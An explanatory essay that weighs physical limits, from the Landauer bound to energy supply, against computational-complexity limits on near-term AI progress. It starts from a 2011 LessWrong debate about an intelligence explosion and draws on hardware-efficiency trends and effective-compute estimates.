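# Physical limits and complexity limits on near-term AI progress

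## The argument and the ideas it needs

Two kinds of limits restrict what a computer can do. Physical limits come from matter and energy. A machine of a given size can perform only so many operations a second, and on ordinary hardware each operation uses some energy. Complexity limits come from mathematics. For some problems, there is a minimum number of steps that any program must take to solve them. People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how far present systems are from each kind of limit, because that distance affects how much AI can still improve. The question comes up most often in discussions of an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones.

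### The exchange on LessWrong

Most of the argument fits into a few comments from 2011 on LessWrong, a forum that hosted many of the early debates about AI risk. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, lukeprog (2011) began collecting objections to the idea of an intelligence explosion on 22 November, with a reply to each. The engineer Jeff Hawkins had objected that a computer that designs faster computers might speed up progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can get, and exponential growth uses exponentially more resources. lukeprog granted that physical limits exist but answered that "they easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system".

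In the comments underneath, the user JoshuaZ suggested that a different obstacle, computational complexity, might limit how far an AI could improve itself, especially by rewriting its own software. JoshuaZ's example was P versus NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in a manageable number of steps, and NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. JoshuaZ wrote that if the classes differ "in a strong sense", software improvement may run into serious limits.

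Vladimir_Nesov, another user, thought this was like pointing out that physics limits intelligence, which is true but "for all practical purposes irrelevant", since the limits lie far above anything humans can do. Vladimir_Nesov also argued that complexity theory deals with problems in a standard form that mathematicians can analyse. To establish a bound on AI, someone would have to give a specific reason why no algorithm could show superhuman competence in the real world, and in Vladimir_Nesov's view nobody understands intelligence well enough to do that.

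JoshuaZ rejected the analogy because the two kinds of limit are at different distances. Koomey's law, the observed trend of computations per joule doubling at a roughly steady rate, could continue for about forty years before reaching physical limits. JoshuaZ expected it to break down sooner but did not think that mattered. Strong versions of the exponential time hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how many steps certain logic problems need, would constrain progress much more severely. Readers' votes favored Vladimir_Nesov's objection, which has 7 points, over JoshuaZ's reply, which has minus 2.

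In the comments on XiXiDu's post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, JoshuaZ explained why such problems could matter to an AI trying to improve itself. Designing a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. Managing a computer's memory involves graph colouring, which asks for labels on connected items such that no two neighbours share one. Both are at least as hard as everything in NP. If designing better hardware and software consists largely of problems like these, the returns on that work could diminish quickly. A reader doubted that this mattered, since a system could still improve itself until it solved a vast number of easier problems. JoshuaZ replied that self-improvement itself seems to fall into the difficult classes, citing circuit boards and memory as examples.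 This argument is strongest when an AI needs the best possible solution, which it often will not. Engineers routinely lay out circuits without finding the shortest possible wiring, because a good layout is enough.

JoshuaZ's position breaks down into three claims that evidence can test:

1. The physical ceilings on computation lie far above present machines.
2. Hardware has room to move toward those ceilings.
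3. When only software improves, complexity bounds are the tighter constraint.

The arguments from physical limits and from complexity limits can fail separately. Chip engineering could stall well below the physical limits, and complexity bounds could be correct but apply to problems that an AI never has to solve exactly.

JoshuaZ conceded several weaknesses in the argument. Almost all the important bounds are conjectures, and if P turned out to equal NP in a practical way, an intelligence explosion might be quite easy. Even if the conjectures hold, the theory ignores constant factors, so a problem that is hard in principle can be manageable at the sizes that arise in practice, and typical cases may be much easier than the worst ones. JoshuaZ also acknowledged a possible bias toward finding one's own field relevant, and conceded that the bounds matter mainly where an AI improves through software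 alone or nearly alone. An AI that can discover and build new physical systems can use all the room that physical limits leave, and JoshuaZ expected complexity to hold it back only weakly.

### Effective compute

Comparing distances requires a unit, and in AI the usual one is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers with a decimal point. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir_Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Energy efficiency is measured in FLOP per joule, and present chips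 achieve about 10^13.

Numbers of this size are easier to handle as orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. When factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add, so a hundredfold gain (two orders) on top of a thousandfold gain (three) comes to five orders.

Raw FLOP leave out the quality of the software. A better training method can reach the same performance with less computation, and researchers fold this in by speaking of *effective compute*:

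effective compute = hardware computation × software efficiency

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of some reference year. Its effective compute is 10^27 FLOP, the amount it would have needed to get the same result with the reference year's methods. Software efficiency is hard to observe directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one way to estimate it. The method places many models on a single scale of capability, then uses data on how much computation each took to train to estimate how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better software. By this estimate, the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

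The formula also gives a way to ask how much room is left. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, splits the hardware term in two and estimates the room in each part:

- Software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more.
- Chip technology could add about 2 orders within the current way of making chips, and about 6 in total if engineers approached the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit of information must cost.
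- Chip production could add about 5 orders with energy captured on Earth. AI's share of electricity could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power could multiply the energy supply about 3,000 times. Capturing all the sun's output would add roughly 9 orders more.

Software and chip technology together would then have room to improve by 18 orders of magnitude, and increasing chip production on Earth would bring the total to 23.

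These figures support JoshuaZ's argument about physics but count against the one about software, because they give software twice as much room to improve as chip technology. However, Forethought reached its software figure by comparing AI training with human learning and then allowing for ways to do better than the brain, without using any theorem about algorithms. Someone who believes that AI will soon need to solve exponentially hard problems can therefore accept the comparison and still expect software to stall on those problems.

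The formula simplifies by treating software efficiency as one number that applies at every scale, but the gains from many improvements vary with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of a network on each piece of text, might save a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. Part of what looks like better software in the larger run would then come from having more hardware, so a laboratory whose hardware stopped growing could not count on such gains.

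### How the number of steps grows

Effective compute measures how many steps a developer can run. Complexity theory studies how many steps solving a problem takes, and especially how that number grows with the size of the problem, n. In the travelling salesman problem, n is the number of stops. The table gives the number of steps for four patterns of growth.

| Growth | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
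|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (n) | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Quadratic (n^2) | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Exponential, base 1.1 (1.1^n) | about 3 | about 117 | about 13,800 |
| Exponential, base 2 (2^n) | 1,024 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would finish 2^50 steps in about a thousandth of a second, but it would need about 40,000 years to finish 2^100 steps.

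More hardware helps some methods far more than others. A millionfold increase lets a linear method handle problems a million times as large, and a quadratic method problems a thousand times as large. A search that takes 2^n steps can increase n by only 20. If it used as much computation as those Claude training runs, 10^26 steps, it would reach about n = 86. Closing the gap of six orders of magnitude between present chips and the Landauer limit would raise that to 106.

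JoshuaZ may concede too much about hardware. If a problem really needs 2^n steps, each doubling of hardware adds only one to the largest n that can be solved in a given time, while an AI already using the best possible algorithm on fixed hardware can't increase n at all. An AI that could build its own chips would therefore still make little progress on such problems. If it kept improving anyway, the more likely explanation would be that its work seldom requires exact solutions to the hardest cases, which would help an AI confined to software just as much.

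The row for base 1.1 is also exponential, but at n = 100 it is still close to the quadratic row. A proof that a problem takes exponential time does not show at what size the running time becomes a problem. To determine that, one also needs to know the base, the constant factors and the sizes that come up in practice.

### Limits on level and limits on speed

JoshuaZ's forty years is how far efficiency could rise divided by how fast it was rising in 2011, and the two can change independently. The Landauer limit concerns only how far, since it caps the FLOP per joule of ordinary computing but doesn't determine when, or whether, engineers reach that cap. Other limits concern only the speed. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches the physical limits. Its companion study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*,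 treats how fast progress would become and how much there would be before it fizzled out as separate questions.

Complexity can limit either the level AI reaches or the speed of its progress. A lower bound on the steps a problem takes limits level, because it caps the size of the cases a given machine can solve. If AI research contains hard problems, each improvement may take more work than the one before, which would slow progress even if no limit on level were near.

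In the comments on lukeprog's post, the user antigonus defined f(x, y) as the time that a designer of intelligence x needs to build a system of intelligence y. It is easy to agree that smarter designers are faster at any fixed task, meaning that f falls as x rises and y stays the same. But an intelligence explosion also requires f(x, x + 1), the time to build a system one step smarter than oneself, to fall quickly as x rises. People keep confusing these two conditions, antigonus complained. The function f(x, y) = e^(y^2 − x^2) satisfies the first but not the second. It was antigonus's example for a related point, that building something slightly stupider than oneself can get easier with intelligence while building something slightly smarter gets harder. With this function, the next step takes e^(2x + 1) units of time, which is about 20 at x = 1, 148 at x = 2 and 1,097 at x = 3. Intelligence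 has no upper limit in this example, but no explosion occurs because each step takes longer than the last.

"Near-term" means the next several years, roughly up to the early 2030s. A distant limit matters in that period only if progress is fast enough to reach it. At Epoch AI's rate of sixfold a year, software efficiency rises by a little under 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, or about 4 in five years, so Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude would last about fifteen years. The rate may not hold. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when AI's contribution to research makes overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. After reading an outside investigation of the company, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appears to have crossed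 this threshold already. If the number of orders of magnitude gained in software efficiency each year also doubled, the 12 orders would last less than eight years.

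## What physics allows

JoshuaZ's first claim was that present machines are far from the physical limits on computation. A computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases. The energy it contains limits how many operations it can perform each second. No signal can travel faster than light, which delays communication between the parts of a large machine. Only the heat limit is close enough to existing hardware to matter in the coming decades.

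### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable cost. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and once a computer resets it to 0 it has only one. The bit's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, has then fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At absolute temperature T, this means heat of at least

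Q = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

The derivation assumes only that the machine permanently loses the old value, so it doesn't cover operations that lose no information. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that John von Neumann was wrong to speculate in the 1950s that each logical step must dissipate kT ln 2 of energy. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be worked out from the output. AND does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs all give 0.

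The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, could erase bits with a hundredth of the energy needed at room temperature. This doesn't help on Earth, because a refrigerator has to do work to pump the heat out into warm surroundings, and even a perfect one would use all the energy saved.

Physicists have tested the bound by erasing single bits, for example with a microscopic particle that sits on one side of a trap or the other. These experiments reached the bound, but only by working very slowly, according to Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*. They proved that the cheapest way to erase a bit in a time τ costs between

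kT (ln 2 + V/2Dτ) and kT (ln 2 + 2V/Dτ)

where V is the variance of the particle's position and D measures how fast it diffuses. V/D is roughly the time the particle would take to wander across the trap by itself. Erasing the bit in that time costs 1.7 to 3.9 times Landauer's minimum, and erasing it ten times faster costs 8 to 30 times the minimum. There may also be a shortest possible time for erasure. The calculations of Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet (2022), in *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling*, suggest that it is ħ/kT, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At room temperature that is about 2.5 × 10^-14 seconds, more than ten thousand times shorter than one clock cycle of a 3-gigahertz processor.

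Potapov (2026), in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, attributes most of the energy loss in real chips to moving data across the chip and to current leaking through the transistors. Moving charge faster wastes more energy, but running slower gives current more time to leak, so each design has a speed that wastes the least energy. For one projected three-dimensional chip, Potapov puts that speed at 2.36 gigahertz. Engineers therefore can't reach Landauer's bound just by slowing such a chip down.

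### From erasures to FLOP

Landauer's bound concerns erased bits, while AI developers count FLOP. Forethought converts one into the other as follows:

1. At room temperature, a joule pays for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.
2. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers (16 bits) and puts out one (8 bits), so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate results and rounds to 10.
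3. Dividing 3 × 10^20 by 10 gives a ceiling of about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.
4. Chips reached about 10^13 FLOP per joule when Forethought wrote the note. The ceiling is about 3 million times higher, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The least certain number here is the 10 bits erased per FLOP. If a FLOP erases 100 bits, the ceiling falls to 3 × 10^18 and the gap to 5.5 orders of magnitude. If it erases only one, the gap grows to 7.5, but a chip could do that only by keeping most of the information that ordinary arithmetic discards. The estimate of 10 seems more likely to be too low than too high. The standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers forms 64 one-bit products and adds them with several dozen adders. If each one-bit multiplication and each adder loses about one bit, the total is closer to 100 than to 10.

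*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a LessWrong post, gives a far higher figure of about a million erasures per FLOP. It starts from a PS5 games console, which performs about 10^13 FLOP a second on 200 watts. At Landauer's bound, the same power would allow nearly 10^23 erasures a second, ten orders of magnitude more. The post attributes six of these orders to the number of erasures in a FLOP and one to inefficiency, which leaves perhaps three between the console and the physical limit. One reader thought a million erasures per FLOP was excessive. If the figure were right, chips at 10^13 FLOP per joule would be only about 30 times below the ceiling. But it is based on an estimate of how many transistors switch during a FLOP, which depends on circuit design. Forethought's figure of 10 is a better guide to the physical limit because it estimates what the arithmetic itself requires.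 The million is more useful for judging how much circuit design would have to change to reach that limit.

The gap is much larger when measured per token, the word or part of a word that AI language models produce at each step. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) assigns 12 bits to each token, which makes Landauer's minimum 3.4 × 10^-20 joules per token. Present systems use about 1.8 joules per token, or 5 × 10^19 times as much. The minimum covers only those 12 bits and leaves out the roughly 10^12 FLOP needed to produce a token. This omission, rather than the inefficiency of chips, accounts for most of the gap. Dividing by 10^12 leaves a gap of 7.7 orders of magnitude per FLOP, about one order of magnitude more than Forethought's. Forethought used the efficiency of chips, while the 1.8 joules also includes overheads such as cooling and power conversion.

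Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025) report in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* that modern computers use a billion times the minimum energy, but they don't specify for which operation. The table shows how much this ratio depends on what is counted.

| Estimate | What it compares with Landauer's bound | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Litowitz and colleagues | One switch of a logic gate | 3 to 6 |
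| Forethought | One 8-bit FLOP, 10 erasures | 6.5 |
| The same with 100 erasures | One 8-bit FLOP | 5.5 |
| The same with a million erasures | One FLOP | 1.5 |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Modern computers in general | 9 |
| Litowitz and colleagues | One token, 12 bits | 19.7 |

The FLOP is the right unit for the hardware term in effective compute. The number of FLOP a model needs per token depends on software, which Forethought counts separately.

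### Reversible computing

A computer that never lost information would not be subject to Landauer's bound. Each of its basic operations would need to give a different output for every input, as NOT does. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the first two, so the gate computes AND without losing information.

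In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation reversibly. Saved intermediate results fill up the memory, and erasing them would use the energy that the machine was meant to save. To avoid this, the computer runs the program forward, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backward, which returns everything except the copy to its starting state. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory. According to Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, if the original program needs T steps and S units of memory, the reversible version can run in time proportional to T with memory of about S × T^a, where a can be as small as one likes.

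Speed is a larger source of waste. Even a reversible operation wastes some energy if it happens quickly, much as an object moving through a liquid meets more drag at higher speed. In circuits that move electric charge gradually, the energy wasted per operation is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed. Running ten times as many of these circuits at a tenth of the speed gives the same output with about a tenth of the waste, but the designer has to pay for the extra hardware. Leakage in present transistors limits how much energy this can save.

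Correcting errors also takes energy. It turns several wrong states into the one right state, which erases information and uses kT ln 2 of energy for each bit of error removed. Sandberg points out that higher energy barriers between 0 and 1 make errors rarer, because the chance that heat knocks a bit over a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT). For a barrier as strong as a molecular bond, about 10^-19 joules, that factor is about 3 × 10^-11 at room temperature. A reversible machine can recover the energy it spends on crossing such barriers, so they need not add to its energy use. It would still have to erase information it took in from outside, since it can't reverse the processes that produced it.

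Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible electronic circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. The ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule applies only to irreversible computing, so Forethought accepts that reversible machines might exceed its figure of six orders of magnitude for chip technology.

### Energy and the speed of operations

Physics limits how fast a computer can run, even one that wastes no energy. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann proposed that a mass m can process at most mc²/h bits a second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. For one kilogram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second. Critics objected that his argument relied on a misreading of the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

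Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, gave a proof that avoids the problem. They asked how quickly an isolated quantum system can change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the one it started in. Suppose the system has energy E_n with probability p_n, measured from its lowest possible energy, and let E be the average. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

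S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−2πi E_n t/h)

The two states are fully distinguishable only when S(t) is zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this inequality to every term of the sum shows that S(t) cannot reach zero before t = h/4E.

A system can therefore flip back and forth between two states at most 4E/h times a second. If it passes through a long series of different states, as a computer does, the maximum is half that, 2E/h. Adding one joule to a computer can therefore raise its speed by at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second. An older bound uses the spread of the energies instead of their average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009) found in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* that a system can reach both bounds when the spread equals the average.

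Lloyd applied the faster rate, 4E/h, to an imaginary one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, mc² = 9 × 10^16 joules, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 2 × 10^31 bits. This would require turning the computer's matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and controlling all of it. Even if the computer made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, it would need to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, about the output of the Sun, to remove its errors fast enough. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds lower than Lloyd's by three orders of magnitude for parallel work and nine for serial work.

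Lloyd also considered ordinary matter, in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, and each could perform about 10^15 operations a second, for a total of 10^40. That is still 10^22 times as fast as the machine in the previous section's example, which performs 10^18 steps a second. But Lloyd's figures depend on almost perfect reversibility. If each of the 10^40 operations erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Heat therefore limits computers that erase bits as they work long before they reach the energy bound.

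### The speed of light

A signal at the speed of light covers about 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip, so a machine larger than that can't act as a single unit within a cycle. To compare machines of different sizes, Sandberg used the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × time per step)

which is roughly the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the machine. It is about 1 for the human brain, whose signals travel at around 100 metres a second. For the microprocessors of 1999 it was between 0.001 and 0.01. Since the human mind acts as a whole over about a tenth of a second, Sandberg calculated that a mind working at human speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down.

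Sandberg's main subject was the "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. One design, named Zeus, is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of Earth. Light takes 0.03 seconds to travel from its centre to its surface, while its processors switch in about a trillionth of a second, so S, the ratio of these two times, is in the tens of billions. Zeus could do an enormous amount of parallel work but would be badly suited to calculations in which each step depends on a result from the far side.

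Heat restricts Zeus too, because the amount of hardware grows with the cube of the radius while the cooling surface grows only with the square. In Sandberg's design, the sphere stays at 4 kelvin and can radiate 10^10 watts, which lets it erase at most 2.6 × 10^32 bits a second. At Sandberg's upper estimate of 10^49 operations a second, fewer than one operation in 10^16 could erase a bit. The speed of light will not limit AI at this scale any time soon, but the same trade-off already affects data centres, where adding machines helps more with work that splits into independent parts than with work that must be done in sequence.

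### Energy for more chips

All the limits so far apply to a machine of a given size or energy supply, but developers can also build more machines. Forethought measures how far this could go by the energy available to run them. It puts data centres at 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI at 10 to 20% of that, so AI's share is 0.1 to 0.3%. The hundredfold rise in this share and the 3,000-fold rise in energy supply would together give AI 300,000 times as much energy, which is where the 5 orders of magnitude for Earth come from.

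Both factors are generous. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 8,500 times the rate at which people use energy, so a 3,000-fold increase in energy use would take about a third of that sunlight, before any losses in the solar panels. Part of the hundredfold increase in AI's share may also have already happened. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that AI used 1.6% of US electricity in 2024 and, on a high projection, will use 7.2% in 2028. A rise from 7.2% to 30% would be only about a fourfold increase.

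The remaining 9 orders of magnitude come from solar collectors in space. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly two billion times what reaches Earth, so enough energy is available for that increase. Collecting all of it would take a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors around the Sun.

How soon the economy could approach these limits depends on how fast it can grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. At that rate, growing by a factor of 300,000 would take about 18 doublings, or 18 years, and using the Sun's full output would take nearly 50 years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a faster estimate, also by Binder, in which a simple solar power system built by abundant robot labor doubles within weeks. If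 each doubling took four weeks, 18 of them would take less than a year and a half. Both estimates apply only once robots can do nearly all the work. Five yearly doublings would multiply output by 32, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, so the larger figures matter before the early 2030s only if that automation comes very soon and the faster estimate is right.

### From a ceiling to a forecast

JoshuaZ needed to show only that physical limits won't stop AI soon, and the evidence is good enough for that. A gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude leaves room for about 22 doublings of efficiency. If each took two years, they would take more than forty years in total, and a tenfold error in the number of erasures per FLOP would change that by less than seven years. The conclusion would be doubtful only if a FLOP had to erase roughly a million bits, because that would leave room for only five doublings.

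Engineers may not use this room for improvement. Lloyd warns that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious designers become. Landauer's bound applies to any device that erases bits, so it doesn't show how to build a good one. Forethought expects the current way of making chips to deliver less than half of the 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Reasoning from physics has sometimes predicted technology well. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. He had worked out that burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen would produce fast enough exhaust and that gunpowder would not. His forecast relied on a specific mechanism and known fuels, and nobody has a comparably specific design for a computer that runs near Landauer's bound. Epoch AI also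 admits that it picked successful examples, and observes that few people work out how hard it would be, even for AI, to build things like Dyson spheres.

A more basic objection is that many of these bounds are too loose to inform a forecast. Lowering Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter by ten orders of magnitude would leave 10^30 operations a second, and no sensible prediction about the 2030s would change. The objection holds for Lloyd's limits and for the Sun's full output. It is weaker for Landauer's bound, which doesn't show when hardware will reach the limit but is tight enough that a ceiling ten orders of magnitude lower would fall below existing chips.

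Loose bounds are more useful for exponential problems, where even a huge increase in computation allows only slightly larger problems to be solved. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running for a year at 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, could finish a search of 2^n steps only up to about n = 193. Lloyd's later paper *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe has performed at most about 10^120 operations since it began, which would raise n to 398. Sandberg, who left such problems out of the 1999 calculations, suspected that complexity and the difficulty of writing reliable software might be harder barriers than physics.

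## How fast hardware has improved and how much room is left

JoshuaZ's figure of forty years relied on Koomey's law, which researchers had only just documented when the comment appeared. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) collected the speed and power use of computers from ENIAC in 1946 to 2009. Most of the speeds came from a historical survey by the economist William Nordhaus, and the team matched them with measurements of the power each machine drew at full load. The number of computations a machine could do per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, which amounts to about 40 doublings, or a trillionfold gain, over the whole period. For personal computers alone, it doubled every 1.52 years from 1975.

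Koomey and colleagues attribute the trend since the 1960s mainly to smaller transistors. Manufacturers shrank transistors to make each one cheaper, and a smaller transistor moves fewer electrons over a shorter distance. Manufacturers also had to cut the power per transistor to keep the heat on a crowded chip manageable.

Hardware also seemed to have plenty of room left to improve. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers that switch with electrons could improve by a factor of 10^11. According to Koomey and colleagues, the industry had achieved a factor of about 4 × 10^4 by 2009, which left a factor of 2.5 million. That is 21 doublings, or 33 years at the old rate, close to JoshuaZ's figure.

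### The slowdown after 2000

The old rate had ended about a decade before JoshuaZ wrote. In slides presenting the data, Koomey (2010) reported that a steady exponential trend accounted for 98% of the variation in efficiency, but a fit that good over six decades can still hide a recent change. *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* reports that when Koomey later looked at the years after 2000 separately, efficiency was doubling only every 2.6 years. Between 2000 and 2009, the old rate would have multiplied efficiency by about 53 and the new one by 11. This fivefold difference hardly shows on a chart that covers a trillionfold gain. Data from the chip company AMD for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the slower trend.

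Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the practice of lowering a chip's voltage in step with the size of its transistors. The energy a transistor uses to switch depends on the square of the voltage, so each reduction saved a lot of power. Engineers had to stop when lower voltages let too much current leak through transistors that were switched off.

Koomey also found that computers in typical use, which sit idle most of the time, kept improving faster than these figures suggest, because engineers cut the power they draw when idle. Lower idle power does little for AI chips that run around the clock.

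### AI chips and shorter numbers

AI chips have improved at about the same pace. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures don't agree, since efficiency doubles in about two years at 40% a year and in 2.7 years at 29%. In Epoch AI's own example, the B200, a 2024 chip from the leading designer Nvidia, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which implies an intermediate doubling time of 2.5 years.

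Part of the progress in AI chips comes from using shorter numbers. A chip multiplies and moves fewer bits when it works with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and as a rough rule, halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. The three halvings from 32 bits to 4 give about an eightfold speedup, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

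Epoch AI finds in its hardware database that the raw speed of graphics chips, the type most used for AI, has risen by only about 20% a year. Total speed per AI chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015, because it also includes gains from shorter numbers and from tensor cores, which are circuits specialized for multiplying blocks of numbers. Over ten years, 20% a year gives a factor of 6 and 60% a year gives a factor of 110, so these two features would have contributed a factor of about 18. Shorter numbers could explain a factor of eight within that. The split is rough because the two growth rates come from different sets of chips.

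Comparing chips at a fixed number length removes the effect of precision. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite a finding that graphics chips working with 32-bit numbers doubled their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years over the previous fifteen years. For 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for Nvidia's H100 (2022) and 2.1 × 10^12 for Meta's MTIA, the most efficient chip in October 2024. That 50% gain in about two years is slower than the 40% a year in the title, but two chips are too few to establish a trend.

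Newer announcements are harder to interpret. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's B300 performs over 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the B200, but a speed gain in one number format is weak evidence about energy efficiency.

### The ceiling for present transistors

Nearly all chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could become, starting from the ways it loses energy. It uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires that carry signals between them, and some current leaks through transistors that are off.

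Ho and colleagues found that leakage was small enough to ignore. The H100's 80 billion transistors would leak 520 watts if they were of an older type, but only about a hundredth of a watt with the type that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s. Potapov, by contrast, counts leakage among the main losses in real chips. Ho and colleagues' conclusion holds only if voltages stay high enough, and very low voltages are one of the main ways to save energy elsewhere.

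That leaves transistors and wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range of values that future chips might reach:

- Q is the energy to switch one transistor, between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. The range starts about ten times above the Landauer limit, because a transistor with less energy would make too many errors.
- N is the number of transistors that switch in each FLOP, between 30 and 3,000. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and typically a tenth of them switch at once. The upper figure adds control circuits and assumes that every transistor switches. The model charges one wire per switch.
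- C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, which determines how much charge the wire takes. It has barely changed in fifteen years, and the most optimistic value in the range is a tenth of the present one.
- L is the average length of a wire, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres, compared with about 240 now.
- V is the voltage, between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 now. Halving it cuts the energy lost in wires by three quarters.

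They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges. The central result was a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers. To convert this to 16-bit numbers, they assumed that energy rises with the square of a number's length in bits, so numbers four times as long take 16 times the energy. This lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

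In a summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that there is room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. One standard deviation in their results is a factor of five in either direction, so there is about a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies outside that range.

The table repeats the comparison for later chips. The last row applies the rule that halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed at the same power.

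| Chip | FLOP per joule | Central CMOS ceiling | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 207 times |
| MTIA, 16-bit | 2.1 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 140 times |
| Forethought's round figure, 8-bit | 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120 times |
| MTIA, scaled to 4-bit | 8.4 × 10^12 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 560 times |

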